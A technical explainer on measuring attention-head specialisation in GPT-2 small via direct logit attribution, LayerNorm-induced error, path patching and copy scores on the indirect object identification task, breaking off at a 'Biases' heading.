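# Measuring whether a transformer component specialises, using its effect on the logits

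## What a head adds to the output, and the task used to study it

An attention head is one of many small units that work side by side inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what algorithm a trained network's weights carry out, and they often assign a single head a specific role, such as copying names or suppressing words the text has already used. Their evidence usually includes a number computed from what the head adds to the scores the model gives each candidate for the next word. How strongly that number supports the claimed role depends on how a transformer builds up its scores and on what researchers mean by that role.

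### From tokens to logits

A language model reads and predicts tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 entries. A space normally belongs to the token after it, so " Mary" with its leading space is a different token from "Mary". The model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentials.

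TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook for a library that researchers use to inspect GPT-2-style models, gives GPT-2 small the prompt "After John and Mary went to the store ...". The model assigns " Mary" a logit of 18.09 and " John" a logit of 15.35. The gap of 2.74 is a logit difference, the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. Exponentiating it gives the ratio of the two probabilities, here about 15 (70% against 4.5%). A single logit can't be interpreted this way, because adding the same constant to every logit changes each logit but not the probabilities or the logit difference.

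A transformer computes its logits from the residual stream, a running vector that it keeps at each token position. In GPT-2 small this vector is 768 numbers long. It starts as an embedding, which is a learned vector for the token plus one for its position. Each layer has a set of attention heads and an MLP (a small feedforward network that works on one position at a time), and these components read the stream and add their outputs to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) explained in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the final vector is therefore the sum of the embedding and all the components' outputs. The model multiplies this vector by the unembedding, a matrix with one column per vocabulary token, to get the logits.

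A dot product with a sum is a sum of dot products, so each logit splits into one term per component:

$$\text{logit}_t = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_{c} \text{out}_c \cdot u_t + b_t$$

Here $\text{out}_c$ is the output of component $c$ at the final position (the embedding counts as a component), $u_t$ is the unembedding column for token $t$, and $b_t$ is a constant. Direct logit attribution means reading off one component's term on a given prompt. The sum is exact, but it doesn't show how each output was produced. A late head's term may depend entirely on what earlier heads wrote.

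The $\sigma$ comes from LayerNorm, a rescaling step that the model applies before each attention or MLP layer reads the stream and once more before the unembedding. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give it as

$$\text{LN}(z) = \frac{z-\mu(z)}{\sigma(z)} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's entries, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Everything in this formula folds neatly into the neighbouring matrices except the division by $\sigma$, which depends on the whole vector and so on every component at once. The usual fix is to run the model, record $\sigma$, and treat it as a constant. TransformerLens defends this as an acceptable approximation, since the scale is a global property of the stream while any one component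 usually cares about only a few directions in it. The price is that the sum ignores how a component's own output changes the scale for all the others.

### What a head reads and what it writes

A head moves information from one token position to another. For the position it writes to, call it $i$, the head gives each position $j$ up to and including $i$ an attention weight $A_{ij}$, and these weights add up to one. Its output is the weighted sum

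$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

with $x_j$ the normalised residual stream at position $j$ and $d_h$ the head's internal width. The QK matrix, the product of the head's query and key weights, fixes where the head attends. The OV matrix, the product of its value and output weights, fixes what the head writes when it attends there. In GPT-2 small the value weights squeeze 768 numbers down to 64 and the output weights expand them again, so a head can only ever write within a 64-dimensional slice of the stream. (Some papers treat vectors as rows, which reverses the order of the products.)

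Where a head reads from and what it writes are largely separable, because once the attention weight is set, the head's effect depends only on the source position. Elhage and colleagues show that this produces what they call bugs. If one head promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the QK matrix determines only that "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and the OV matrix determines only that attending to "keep" promotes "mind" and "bay".

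One can also multiply the OV matrix by the embedding on one side and the unembedding on the other. This gives a table with an entry for every pair of tokens, showing how much the head raises the logit of one when it attends to the other. For a vocabulary of 50,000, the table has 2.5 billion entries, and statistics read from weights are summaries of it. The entries describe the head's effect only if the stream at a position contains just that position's token, which is true only at the very start of the model. By layer 9, earlier heads and MLPs have added a great deal, so a head that attends to a full stop may be reading a summary of the sentence that an earlier component stored there.

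### Two names, one of them repeated

Most of the methods here were developed around one task, called indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how a model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct completion is "Mary". Mary is the indirect object (IO) and John is the subject (S). S1 and S2 are John's first and second appearances, and END is the last position, where the model has to predict the name. They generated sentences from 15 templates and a list of 100 English first names, each a single token so that positions line up across sentences.

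Their model was GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in all. Each head is named by its layer and its number within the layer, both counted from zero, so 9.6 and L9H6 are the same head. The model is tiny by today's standards but does this task well. Over 100,000 sentences, the mean logit difference between IO and S was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and IO outscored S 99.3% of the time. The mean probability of IO was only 49%, with much of the rest going to other grammatical continuations such as "the" or "them". The logit difference leaves these out so that it measures only the choice between the two names, not whether the model produces a name at all.

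The logit difference doesn't remove every unwanted effect. John is a more common token than Mary, and TransformerLens notes that the bias of the final LayerNorm alone raises the John logit by 1 relative to Mary's. Running every prompt twice, once with each name as the right answer, cancels this effect.

Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit for the task, a set of components and connections that they claim carries it out. At S2, duplicate token heads attend back to S1 and signal that the name has occurred before. Induction heads, which normally continue repeated sequences, deliver a similar signal by another route. At END, S-inhibition heads read that signal from S2 and use it to steer the attention of the name mover heads (9.9, 9.6 and 10.0) away from John. The name movers therefore attend mostly to Mary and raise the logit for Mary. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes and recovers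 most of the model's logit difference when it runs alone. It includes two unexpected classes: negative name mover heads (10.7 and 11.10), which lower the logit of the name they attend to, and backup name mover heads, which take over the copying if the regular ones are missing. Wang and colleagues used the copy score, a test on a head's OV matrix, as part of their evidence that name movers copy names in general.

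### Taking a head away

The name movers write in Mary's direction, but showing that the model relies on them requires an intervention. Ablation replaces a component's output with zero or an average to see what changes. Wang and colleagues preferred the average, because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may use the typical output as if it were a constant. They averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, which keeps the information that a name belongs at that point in the sentence but removes information about which name is repeated.

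Path patching is more selective: it replaces a head's output with its output on another prompt, but only along chosen routes through the model.

The total effect of a component is the change in the logits when one alters it and recomputes everything after it. The direct effect is the change when one alters its output only where that output reaches the unembedding, with all other components unchanged. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) expresses both in the notation of causal inference. It shows that when the component's output is replaced with zero and the normalisation scale is held fixed, the direct effect is the same size as the component's own term in the sum for the logit. Direct logit attribution therefore measures the direct effect, while ordinary ablation measures the total effect. The two can differ greatly, partly because of self-repair, in which later components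 compensate for a removed one.

Wang and colleagues use "direct effect on the logits" in a slightly broader sense than the definition above. They freeze the other attention heads but let the later MLPs change, so their figures also include the head's effect through those MLPs.

### What "specialises" could mean

Suppose somebody reports that head 9.9 specialises in copying names. This might be any of three claims:

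- On the IOI task, the head copies names.
- Whenever the head is active, on whatever text, it copies names.
- The head does nothing but copy names.

Each is much harder to establish than the one above it. A head could copy every name in its input and still fail the last test, for example because it also copies cities or raises the logit of a matching pronoun along with that of the name.

Heads are often called specialised on evidence from a single task. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026), for instance, studies a model that places digits in a grid and calls some of its heads specialised. Direct logit attribution shows one head lowering the logits of digits already present in its part of the grid, and the paper also reports mean ablations. The label is sensible as long as it isn't extended to other inputs, where a head may do something different. Induction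 heads, for example, are named for continuing repeated sequences, but in the IOI circuit their output serves as a pointer to where John first appeared.

Head 10.7 is the best case for going further. On IOI it lowers the right answer's logit. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied it on OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data, and found a more general behaviour. When earlier components predict a token that already occurs in the context, 10.7 attends to that token and lowers its logit. They sampled completions from the 5% where the head had most effect, and 80% fitted this description. They then deleted everything in the head except this mechanism, which preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's output distribution. The label "negative name mover" was therefore accurate but much too narrow, since the head suppresses other repeated tokens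 as well as names. But even for a head studied this closely, nearly a quarter of the effect is unaccounted for, so I don't see how one could conclude that the head does nothing else.

Many heads are probably less specialised than 10.7. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, cites a head in a four-layer transformer that serves several functions depending on context, and concludes that ablating such a head can reveal its importance without revealing its function. The review also suggests that the problem grows with model size. By contrast, Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, tested six models for 20 predefined relations, such as country to capital, and found that the smaller models tended to implement more relations in a single head. Twenty relations are a small sample of what a head might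 do, so this result is not conclusive, but it is a reason not to assume that heads in a small model are simple.

### Running prompts or reading weights

Some of the statistics behind these claims come from running the model on prompts and recording what the head does. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a study of repeated names in models of 160 million to 1 billion parameters, uses mean ablation to identify one suppressing head per model, then measures how much that head's output lowers the repeated name's logit (by 6.22 in the smallest model). *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) likewise scores a head by how much its output contributes to the answer's logit. Scoring heads by attention weights alone would miss those whose OV matrix turns the text they attend to into something else.

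Other statistics need no prompts. They come from multiplying out the token-by-token table and counting, for example, how often a token promotes itself. This covers the whole vocabulary with little compute. Elhelo and Geva stress that a head can behave differently on inputs nobody thought to try, a weakness of prompts that this method avoids. However, it assumes that the head attends fully to one token and that the residual stream at that position holds little besides that token.

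McDougall and colleagues measured what head 10.7 suppresses, both from its weights and on real text. From the weights, 84.70% of vocabulary tokens were among the ten tokens the head would suppress most when attending to them. On real text, when the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78.24% of the time. The agreement is encouraging, though only the first percentage weights rare and common tokens equally.

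## Computing a head's direct contribution to the answer

Once a model has shown that it can do a task, researchers usually compute direct logit attribution before anything else. It takes one run of the model per prompt, and the rest is dot products. On the IOI task the procedure is:

1. Run the model on a prompt and cache (store) what each head, each MLP and the embedding wrote to the residual stream at the last position, along with the scale $\sigma$ that the final LayerNorm used there.
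2. Divide each cached output by that $\sigma$.
3. Take the dot product of the result with the answer direction, which is the unembedding column of the correct name minus the column of the wrong name.
4. Average over prompts, separately for each component.

For $N$ prompts, the attribution of component $c$ is

$$a_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\text{out}_c^{(n)} \cdot \left(u_{IO}^{(n)} - u_{S}^{(n)}\right)}{\sigma^{(n)}}$$

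where the answer direction depends on $n$ because the names change from prompt to prompt.

TransformerLens handles the rest of LayerNorm before the run by shifting the weights so that every component's output has mean zero and multiplying the learned gains into the unembedding. The gains are easy to forget, but they weight the 768 entries unequally, so leaving them out rotates the answer direction as well as changing the units.

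The notebook demonstrates the procedure on eight prompts in four pairs. One pair is "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to" and the same sentence with Mary giving the bag. All eight prompts are 15 tokens long, so the last position has the same index in each. The model's average logit difference is 3.552, and projecting the whole final residual stream onto the answer direction also gives 3.552. This check is worth copying because a wrong position or a missing gain can still produce plausible numbers for individual heads.

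The logit difference can be broken down by layer first and then by head. The logit lens, which projects the partial residual stream after each layer, shows that GPT-2 small can't do the task at all until layer 7. Attention in layer 9 produces nearly all of the logit difference, and attention in layers 10 and 11 reduces it. Splitting those layers into heads gives large positive terms for heads 9.6 and 9.9 and large negative terms for 10.7 and 11.10. According to TransformerLens, head 10.7 shifts the odds towards the wrong name by a factor of seven, an attribution of about −1.9.

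The average hides a lot of variation. When Sid gives Dan an apple, the logit difference is 1.72, and when Dan gives Sid the apple it is 5.28. The mean of the two, 3.50, reflects how well the model tracks which name is repeated. Half the gap between them, 1.78, is a preference for Sid that has nothing to do with who gives the apple. Averaging over the pair cancels this preference, and it does the same for every component's attribution. (Sid comes second in the opening clause of both prompts, so the preference could be for the name or for its place. One would have to swap the order as well to find out.)

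### Choosing the answer direction

Taking the logit difference cancels whatever the two unembedding columns share. If we projected onto the Mary column alone, a head that adds the same constant to every logit would get a score for it without affecting any probability. Adding the same fixed vector to every column of the unembedding would also change every component's attribution to the Mary logit, without changing any prediction. Part of a single-logit score therefore depends on an arbitrary feature of the weights.

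Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change a log probability either, but a log probability can't be split into one term per component. It equals the token's logit minus the logarithm of a sum of exponentials over the whole vocabulary, and that logarithm depends on all the components together. It cancels when we subtract the log probabilities of two tokens, leaving the difference between their logits, which is a sum of one term per component.

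Some tasks have many right and wrong answers. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two-digit number above 32 is a valid continuation. They scored the model by the total probability of the valid years minus that of the invalid ones. This score suits the task but isn't linear in the residual stream, so they used interventions to measure each component's effect on it. To see what a component writes, they projected its output onto every two-digit year.

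On IOI the natural wrong answer is the repeated name, since the task is to choose between the two names. With this choice, a head that lowers John's logit by 1 and leaves Mary's alone gets the same score as a head that raises Mary's by 1 and leaves John's alone. Showing that a head *raises* the right name therefore requires looking at the two logits separately, relative to a common baseline such as the average logit over the vocabulary. TransformerLens has an option to centre the unembedding in this way.

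The choice of wrong answer affects which heads score highly. If " the" replaced " John", the score would include whatever leads the model to produce a name at all. If the wrong answer were a name that doesn't occur in the sentence, a head that copies both John and Mary would score highly, whereas against John it would score close to zero. Wang and colleagues found that heads 10.2 and 11.9, two of their backup name movers, attend about equally to both names and write both, so a score near zero on the usual contrast doesn't show that a head has no effect on the logits.

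### Splitting a head's contribution by source token

A head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to, so its attribution splits further into one term per position:

$$a_h = \sum_{j} A_{\text{END},j}\; \frac{(W_{OV}\, x_j) \cdot (u_{IO} - u_S)}{\sigma}$$

With the attention weights and $\sigma$ fixed, the split is exact apart from constants due to the head's biases. For a head like 10.2, it separates a positive term at Mary's position from a negative term at John's position that largely cancels it in the total. Each term covers everything the head reads from a position, not just the token there.

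Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, used this split on much larger models, for prompts in which the system message and the user's request conflict (for example, one requires an answer in English and the other in French). For each head, they separately summed the terms from the system message and those from the user's request, using the logit of the token the model was about to produce. Where the user's total was larger, they scaled up the head's stored value vectors for the system message and scaled down those for the user's request. Across models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, the share of answers that followed the system message rose from under 18% to as much as 92%.

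They ignored normalisation when computing the terms. Leaving out the division by $\sigma$ is harmless, because both totals for a head come from the same prompt and would be divided by the same number. Using a single logit is more questionable, because a head that raises every token's logit when it attends to the user's request would have a large total for the user without favouring French over English.

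### A worked example

A model with a residual stream of two numbers and a vocabulary of two names is the smallest example that shows both the method and its main flaw. Mary's unembedding column is (1, 0) and John's is (0, 1), so the answer direction is (1, −1). Head A writes (4, 1), head B writes (−1, 0.5), and the rest of the model writes (2, 1.5), so the final residual stream is their sum, (5, 3).

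Without normalisation, A contributes 4 − 1 = 3 to the logit difference between Mary and John, B contributes −1 − 0.5 = −1.5, and the rest contributes 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. These add up to the full difference, 5 − 3 = 2.

We can now add a scaling step. Many recent models use RMSNorm, which divides the stream by the root mean square of its entries without subtracting the mean. It also suits this example better than full LayerNorm, which would preserve only the sign of the difference between the vector's two entries. The root mean square of (5, 3) is $\sqrt{(25+9)/2} \approx 4.12$. Dividing by it changes the logit difference to 0.49 and A's attribution to 3/4.12 = 0.73.

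Removing A's output from the final stream leaves the vector (1, 2), which favours John by 1. This vector is much shorter than the original, with a root mean square of 1.58, and rescaling it gives a logit difference of −1/1.58 = −0.63. The logit difference therefore falls from 0.49 to −0.63, so A's direct effect is 1.12, about one and a half times its attribution.

| Component | Writes | Towards Mary minus John | Attribution (fixed scale) | Direct effect (scale recomputed) |
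|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | (4, 1) | 3 | 0.73 | 1.12 |
| Head B | (−1, 0.5) | −1.5 | −0.36 | −0.28 |
| The rest | (2, 1.5) | 0.5 | 0.12 | −0.15 |
| Sum | (5, 3) | 2 | 0.49 | 0.69 |

People use attributions in spite of this because they add up to the model's logit difference, as the bottom row shows, and the direct effects don't. The row above it is more worrying, because the rest of the model has a positive attribution but a negative direct effect. Its output points slightly towards Mary, but it also lengthens the stream, which shrinks the larger preference for Mary that A and B produce together. In this example the shrinking outweighs the slight push towards Mary.

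The gap has a simple formula. Write $r$ for the final stream, $c$ for the component's output, $d$ for the answer direction and $\sigma(\cdot)$ for the scale of a vector. Then

$$\text{direct effect} = \frac{c \cdot d}{\sigma(r)} + \left(\frac{1}{\sigma(r)} - \frac{1}{\sigma(r-c)}\right)(r-c)\cdot d$$

The first term is the attribution. The second is the change in scale multiplied by the other components' contribution to the answer. This second term is small when removing the component hardly changes the scale, or when the other components barely favour either answer. Neither condition holds for head A, and its second term is 0.39.

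### How large the error is in GPT-2

In a real model one head is a small part of the stream, so one might expect the second term to be negligible. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured it. They took 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens of ordinary text and computed both quantities for every head in GPT-2 small, using the logit of the correct next token. They then divided the average absolute gap by the average absolute direct effect. The error was 49%, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%. (The same calculation on the three rows of the toy example happens to give 48%.)

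They repeated the measurement on a version of GPT-2 small that works without LayerNorm, and the error was exactly zero. It had to be zero because the modified model divides by the same constant on every input, so removing a head can't change the scale and the second term of the formula vanishes. A control model, which they fine-tuned for the same number of steps with LayerNorm left in place, is a more informative comparison. Its error was 58%, so fine-tuning alone doesn't shrink the gap.

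An error of half the effect doesn't carry over directly to IOI, because Baroni and colleagues used a single logit, which the formula suggests makes the error larger. On the prompt where GPT-2 small gives Mary a logit of 18.09 and a lead of 2.74 over John, if removing some head changed the scale by 2%, the Mary logit would shift by roughly 0.36 and the lead by only about 0.05, leaving constants aside. The shift in the single logit is also subject to the arbitrariness described earlier, since adding the same vector to every unembedding column changes it. The error for logit differences may well be much smaller than 49%, but confirming that would require measuring it.

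Hanna and colleagues made a similar comparison on their year sentences, to check whether LayerNorm might make their projections misleading. They measured the direct effect of each of the three most important neurons in the layer 10 MLP on the logits of all the two-digit years. For each neuron, they replaced its output, only on the direct route to the logits, with its output on a sentence whose start year ended in 01. The effects had essentially the same patterns as the projections and differed only in magnitude. Patching the ten most important neurons together also gave the same result as adding up their separate effects, which would not happen if the LayerNorm scale changed much.

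This result is more reassuring than Baroni and colleagues' figure, but the two are compatible. Hanna and colleagues compared patterns across years, and a pattern stays the same if every value is off by the same factor or shifted by the same amount. They also left the scale out of their projections, so the magnitudes were bound to differ. And a single neuron, one of 3,072 in its MLP, will often change the length of the stream less than a whole head does. Together, the two studies suggest that attribution is a good guide to which outputs a component favours but a poor guide to how strongly it favours them.

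Baroni and colleagues saw no consistent proportional relationship between the size of the gap and the size of the effect, which is evidence against correcting the magnitudes with a single factor. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, by contrast, describes the LayerNorm error as roughly the same factor for all heads at a given step, so that it inflates magnitudes but doesn't change the ranking. That is correct for the division by $\sigma$, which all heads share. But the ranking may change if one recomputes the scale without the component, because the second term differs between components and can even reverse a sign, as in the table.

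*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), which attributes the difference between two answer logits, points out that even a high correlation between attributions and measured effects places no bound on the error. If every attribution were half the true effect, the correlation would be perfect, but each attribution would still be 50% too small.

For a handful of heads, there is little reason to rely on the approximation. The direct effect can be computed without another run of the model by subtracting the head's output from the final stream, both of which are already in the cache, then rescaling and projecting again. Unlike attributions, direct effects are not additive, so it makes sense to use attributions to survey all 144 heads and direct effects to report on the few that stand out.

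### Models without LayerNorm

The alternative is to study a model in which attribution is exact. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, made the first such version of GPT-2 small. He replaced the varying scale with a constant, the average over a few prompts. This worked when he did it one LayerNorm at a time, with some fine-tuning in between. Doing it everywhere at once damaged the model beyond repair, even though the scale varies little between inputs except at a few special positions. Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters.

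Removing LayerNorm reduces performance only slightly. On held-out OpenWebText, Baroni and colleagues' small model without LayerNorm has a loss of 3.08, compared with 3.01 for the control and 3.10 for the original. On a filtered version of the Pile, a broader text collection, its loss is 2.88, compared with 2.79 for the original.

A head may not do the same thing in the modified model. Baroni and colleagues found that their models without LayerNorm are noticeably overconfident. The share of heads that direct a large part of their attention to the first token also fell from 55% to 45%, which matters to anyone studying attention heads. Heimersheim says nobody knows whether findings transfer back to the original model, although he thinks they might. An exact attribution for head 9.9 in the modified model therefore describes a slightly different head. It would be most useful as a check on the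 original model's result, because if 9.9 stands out in both models, LayerNorm probably isn't the reason.

### The five heads that write the answer

Wang and colleagues didn't find the name movers by direct logit attribution. They used path patching, which avoids the fixed-scale approximation, and tested all 144 heads in turn:

1. Run the model on an IOI sentence and on the same sentence with three unrelated names, and cache both runs.
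2. Run the IOI sentence again, replacing the chosen head's output at END with its output from the other sentence. Hold every other head at its original output, but recompute the MLPs and LayerNorms.
3. Record how much the logit difference changes, and average over at least 200 pairs of sentences.

Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect on the logit difference. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 made it drop sharply, so these heads normally raise it in favour of the right name. Patching 10.7 or 11.10 made it rise, so these heads normally lower it.

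Unlike attribution, this measurement includes the route through later MLPs, recomputes the scale, and compares the head's output with its output for unrelated names instead of with zero. A head that adds the same vector whatever the names are could have a large attribution but would have no effect in this measurement.

Yet the two methods largely agree. Using eight prompts and simple dot products, TransformerLens gives 9.6, 9.9, 10.7 and 11.10 as the strongest heads, with other name movers contributing less. The errors in attribution are therefore too small to change the main result on this task. This may be partly because a few late heads write straight to the output. In other cases, the later MLPs matter a great deal. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, found late heads in a Gemma model that had zero direct attribution but still affected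 the answer when ablated, because they act through the MLPs after them.

Path patching shows that heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 favour Mary, but it doesn't show how. Wang and colleagues found that on average the three heads put 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object, and proposed that they copy whatever name they attend to. To test this, they plotted each head's attention to Mary in each sentence against the dot product of its output with Mary's unembedding column. They did the same for John, adding up the attention to his two appearances. The correlation between attention and the dot product was above 0.81 over 500 samples.

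Some correlation is expected, because the term for each source position is the attention weight multiplied by a second number, which measures how strongly the head writes the name per unit of attention. If that second number were large for some names and near zero for others, the points would scatter widely. A high correlation is evidence that the second number is fairly steady across names.

However, these heads usually attend a lot to Mary and little to John, so the plot contains one group of points with high attention and another with low. If the correlation pools the two groups, part of it may simply reflect the distance between them. Separate correlations for each name would be more convincing.

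In a footnote, Wang and colleagues say that the dot products in this plot are not properly scaled, because they leave out the final LayerNorm. They tried ways of including it, found them complicated, and got similar plots and correlations. This is plausible because LayerNorm would divide Mary's point and John's point in the same sentence by the same $\sigma$, leaving their relative heights unchanged. $\sigma$ does vary between sentences, but Heimersheim observed that it varies little, which suggests that this adds only modest noise. A correlation also doesn't depend on units. However, the vertical axis can't be read as logits without the scaling, so a point at 20 doesn't mean that the head adds 20 to Mary's logit.

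The pattern may also be specific to GPT-2 small. In a preliminary analysis of GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly influence the logits, but not all of these heads attend to the two names. Even in GPT-2 small, the scatter plot covers only names in IOI sentences, at positions where a name mover was likely to attend. To test whether the heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues left attention out of the calculation and computed a copy score from each head's OV matrix.

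## Computing the copy score of a head

The copy score is the share of test names that a head would place among its five highest-ranked output tokens if it attended to the name and nothing else. Wang and colleagues computed it for heads in GPT-2 small roughly as follows, where `W_OV` is the head's OV matrix:

```
hits = 0
for x, name in samples:              # 1,000 samples
    out = W_OV @ x                   # what the head writes at full attention
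    logits = unembed(final_layernorm(out))
    if name in top_k(logits, k=5):
        hits += 1
copy_score = hits / len(samples)
```

Each sample is a name in an IOI sentence. The vector `x` is the residual stream at the name's position after the first MLP layer, when the model has processed little besides the name. Multiplying `x` by the OV matrix gives what the head would write if its attention weight on the name were 1. The next line computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary, as if this output were the whole final residual stream.

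Wang and colleagues mention the unembedding before the final LayerNorm when they describe the score, but the model applies the LayerNorm first, as the paper's outline of GPT-2 shows. The final LayerNorm has 768 learned gains and 768 learned biases, so it fits the residual stream but not a list of 50,000 logits. A LayerNorm with no learned parameters could run on the logits, but it would subtract one number from all of them and divide them all by another, which can't change which five are highest.

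Anyone who wants to reproduce the published figures exactly should still check the released code, because the description leaves other details open. One is how to handle the learned gains of the LayerNorm before the head's layer. TransformerLens multiplies these gains into the value weights. With unprocessed weights, one has to apply the gains to `x` before the multiplication.

All three name movers (9.9, 9.6 and 10.0) have copy scores above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

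The copy score can't distinguish heads that suppress names from heads that have nothing to do with names. A head that strongly lowers Mary's logit puts Mary near the bottom of the ranking, so its copy score is zero, the same as for an unrelated head. Wang and colleagues repeated the calculation with the sign of the OV matrix reversed, which moves the most suppressed tokens to the top. The two negative name movers (10.7 and 11.10) have a negative copy score of 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

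These percentages are less precise than they would be with 1,000 independent samples, because the names came from a list of 100 and each one appears about ten times on average. The ten vectors for a name differ slightly, because attention in the first layer has already mixed in some context, but they will usually all pass or all fail. If they always agreed, the effective sample size would be 100, and the standard error of a 95% score would be about 2.2 percentage points instead of 0.7. A difference between 95% and 98% therefore means little, though one between 95% and 20% is far too large to be sampling error.

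### Why chance is the wrong baseline

If a head ranked the vocabulary at random, a given name would be in the top five about 0.01% of the time (5 in 50,000). The average head's negative score is 12%, about 1,200 times higher. A head with a negative score of 5% would therefore be far above chance but well below average.

To find out whether the name movers copy names more than other heads do, we have to compare their scores with those of other heads, not with chance. The chance baseline assumes a head whose output is unrelated to the token it reads, and few heads in a trained model are like that. A head can also beat chance without copying anything. For example, if a head raises all 100 names on the list above every other token, in an order unrelated to the name it is reading, each name will be in the top five 5% of the time.

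An average just under 20% doesn't show how the scores are distributed. Every head could score about 20%, or 28 of the 144 heads could score 100% and the rest zero. Elhelo and Geva's results suggest that the second case is closer to the truth. Their method, which also works from the weights, classified all three name movers as copying names and both negative name movers as suppressing them. When they applied it to every head in GPT-2 small, it found 21 more name-copying heads, bringing the total to 24, or one in six. Wang and colleagues had identified only six of the other 21.

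Suppose the copy score picks out the same 24 heads, which is only roughly plausible because the two tests differ. Then 21 of the 141 heads that aren't name movers would also pass, so a pass would multiply the odds that a head is a name mover by about seven. Using chance as the baseline would give a factor of 10,000 instead.

The three passes together are stronger evidence than any one of them. Wang and colleagues had picked out these heads by path patching, without using the copy score. If one head in six passes, three heads picked at random would all pass about once in 200 tries. If copying heads cluster in the late layers, where all three name movers are, three heads picked from those layers would all pass more often, so it would be fairer to compare the name movers with other heads in layers 9 to 11. Anyone publishing a head's copy score should also give the scores of all the other heads,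 or at least the head's rank among them.

### The starting vector

Wang and colleagues used the stream after the first MLP as the input for the calculation, rather than the name's raw embedding, which is the obvious choice because it depends on the token alone. They had some evidence that the first MLP is special, since the model still did the task well when they knocked out any single MLP except that one. A commenter on *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo*, a forum post about how another model of the same size does the task, describes GPT-2's first MLP as basically part of the embedding. On this view, later heads have learned to process names as they appear after the first MLP, so feeding them the raw embedding tests them on an input they never receive.

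Raw embeddings cause a further problem, because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its embedding and its unembedding. According to another comment on the post, multiplying a GPT-2 embedding directly by the unembedding nearly always gives the input token as the top token. In GPT-Neo, the same calculation always gives the token with the longest vector. With raw embeddings, a head that passes on its input unchanged would therefore have a copy score near 100% in GPT-2 and near zero in GPT-Neo. One can check for this by running the whole calculation with the identity matrix in place of the OV matrix, which shows how much of the score comes from the embedding alone.

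The state after the first MLP doesn't represent only the name. Two of the heads that detect duplicates in the IOI circuit, 0.1 and 0.10, are in the first layer, so the vector at John's second appearance already contains some information about his first appearance. Running the model on each name separately would avoid this.

The larger gap comes from what the layers in between add to the stream before a head like 9.9 reads it. Because the OV matrix is linear, 9.9's output is, apart from normalisation, the sum of a part due to the early state and a part due to everything added since. The copy score tests only the early part. Using the actual layer 9 stream would include both parts, but a success would be harder to interpret, since an earlier component might have written the prediction that the head appears to copy.

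### How many places count as the top

Checking only the highest-ranked token would be too strict. A head that raises " Mary" will probably also raise "Mary" without the space, and perhaps " Maria" and " Marie". If any of these ranked slightly higher, the head would fail on a name it clearly copies. Checking the top 100 would be too lenient, because the head from the earlier example that raises all the listed names regardless of its input would score 100%. Five is a reasonable compromise, though three or ten would be too.

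The average head's score also rises with the number of places, so a score and its baseline have to use the same cutoff, and figures from different papers are hard to compare. McDougall and colleagues' figure for head 10.7, 84.70%, counts the ten most suppressed tokens and covers the whole vocabulary. It is lower than the 98% on names even though ten places are easier to reach than five, presumably because common first names are easier to suppress precisely than most of the vocabulary. Five places is also a stricter test in some newer models, which have several times as many tokens as GPT-2.

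The simplest solution is to store each name's rank and plot the share of names within the top $k$ for every $k$. This takes no extra computation, because the ranking already exists. If the curve for a name mover is far above the curves for other heads at every $k$, the choice of $k = 5$ doesn't matter.

### Which names

Every name in the test is a single token, so most are common. A rarer name is split into several tokens, and a head would have to copy the right one at each step to reproduce it, which the copy score doesn't test. Some single-token names, such as Mark and Grace, are also ordinary words, and the first-layer state may not show which meaning applies.

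Results for individual names would be more informative than the total. Variengien, who co-wrote the IOI paper, suspects that different names trigger different internal structures in GPT-2 small. This was a guess about the source of noise in a different test of the circuit, but it is a reason to check which names fail. With a score of 95%, about five of the 100 names fail. If all five are also ordinary words, the head may be processing them as words, whereas five unrelated names would suggest general noise.

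A test on names also can't show that a head's copying is specific to names. In GPT-2 medium, Elhelo and Geva's method assigned name copying to heads that other researchers had identified as copying colours.

### Biases

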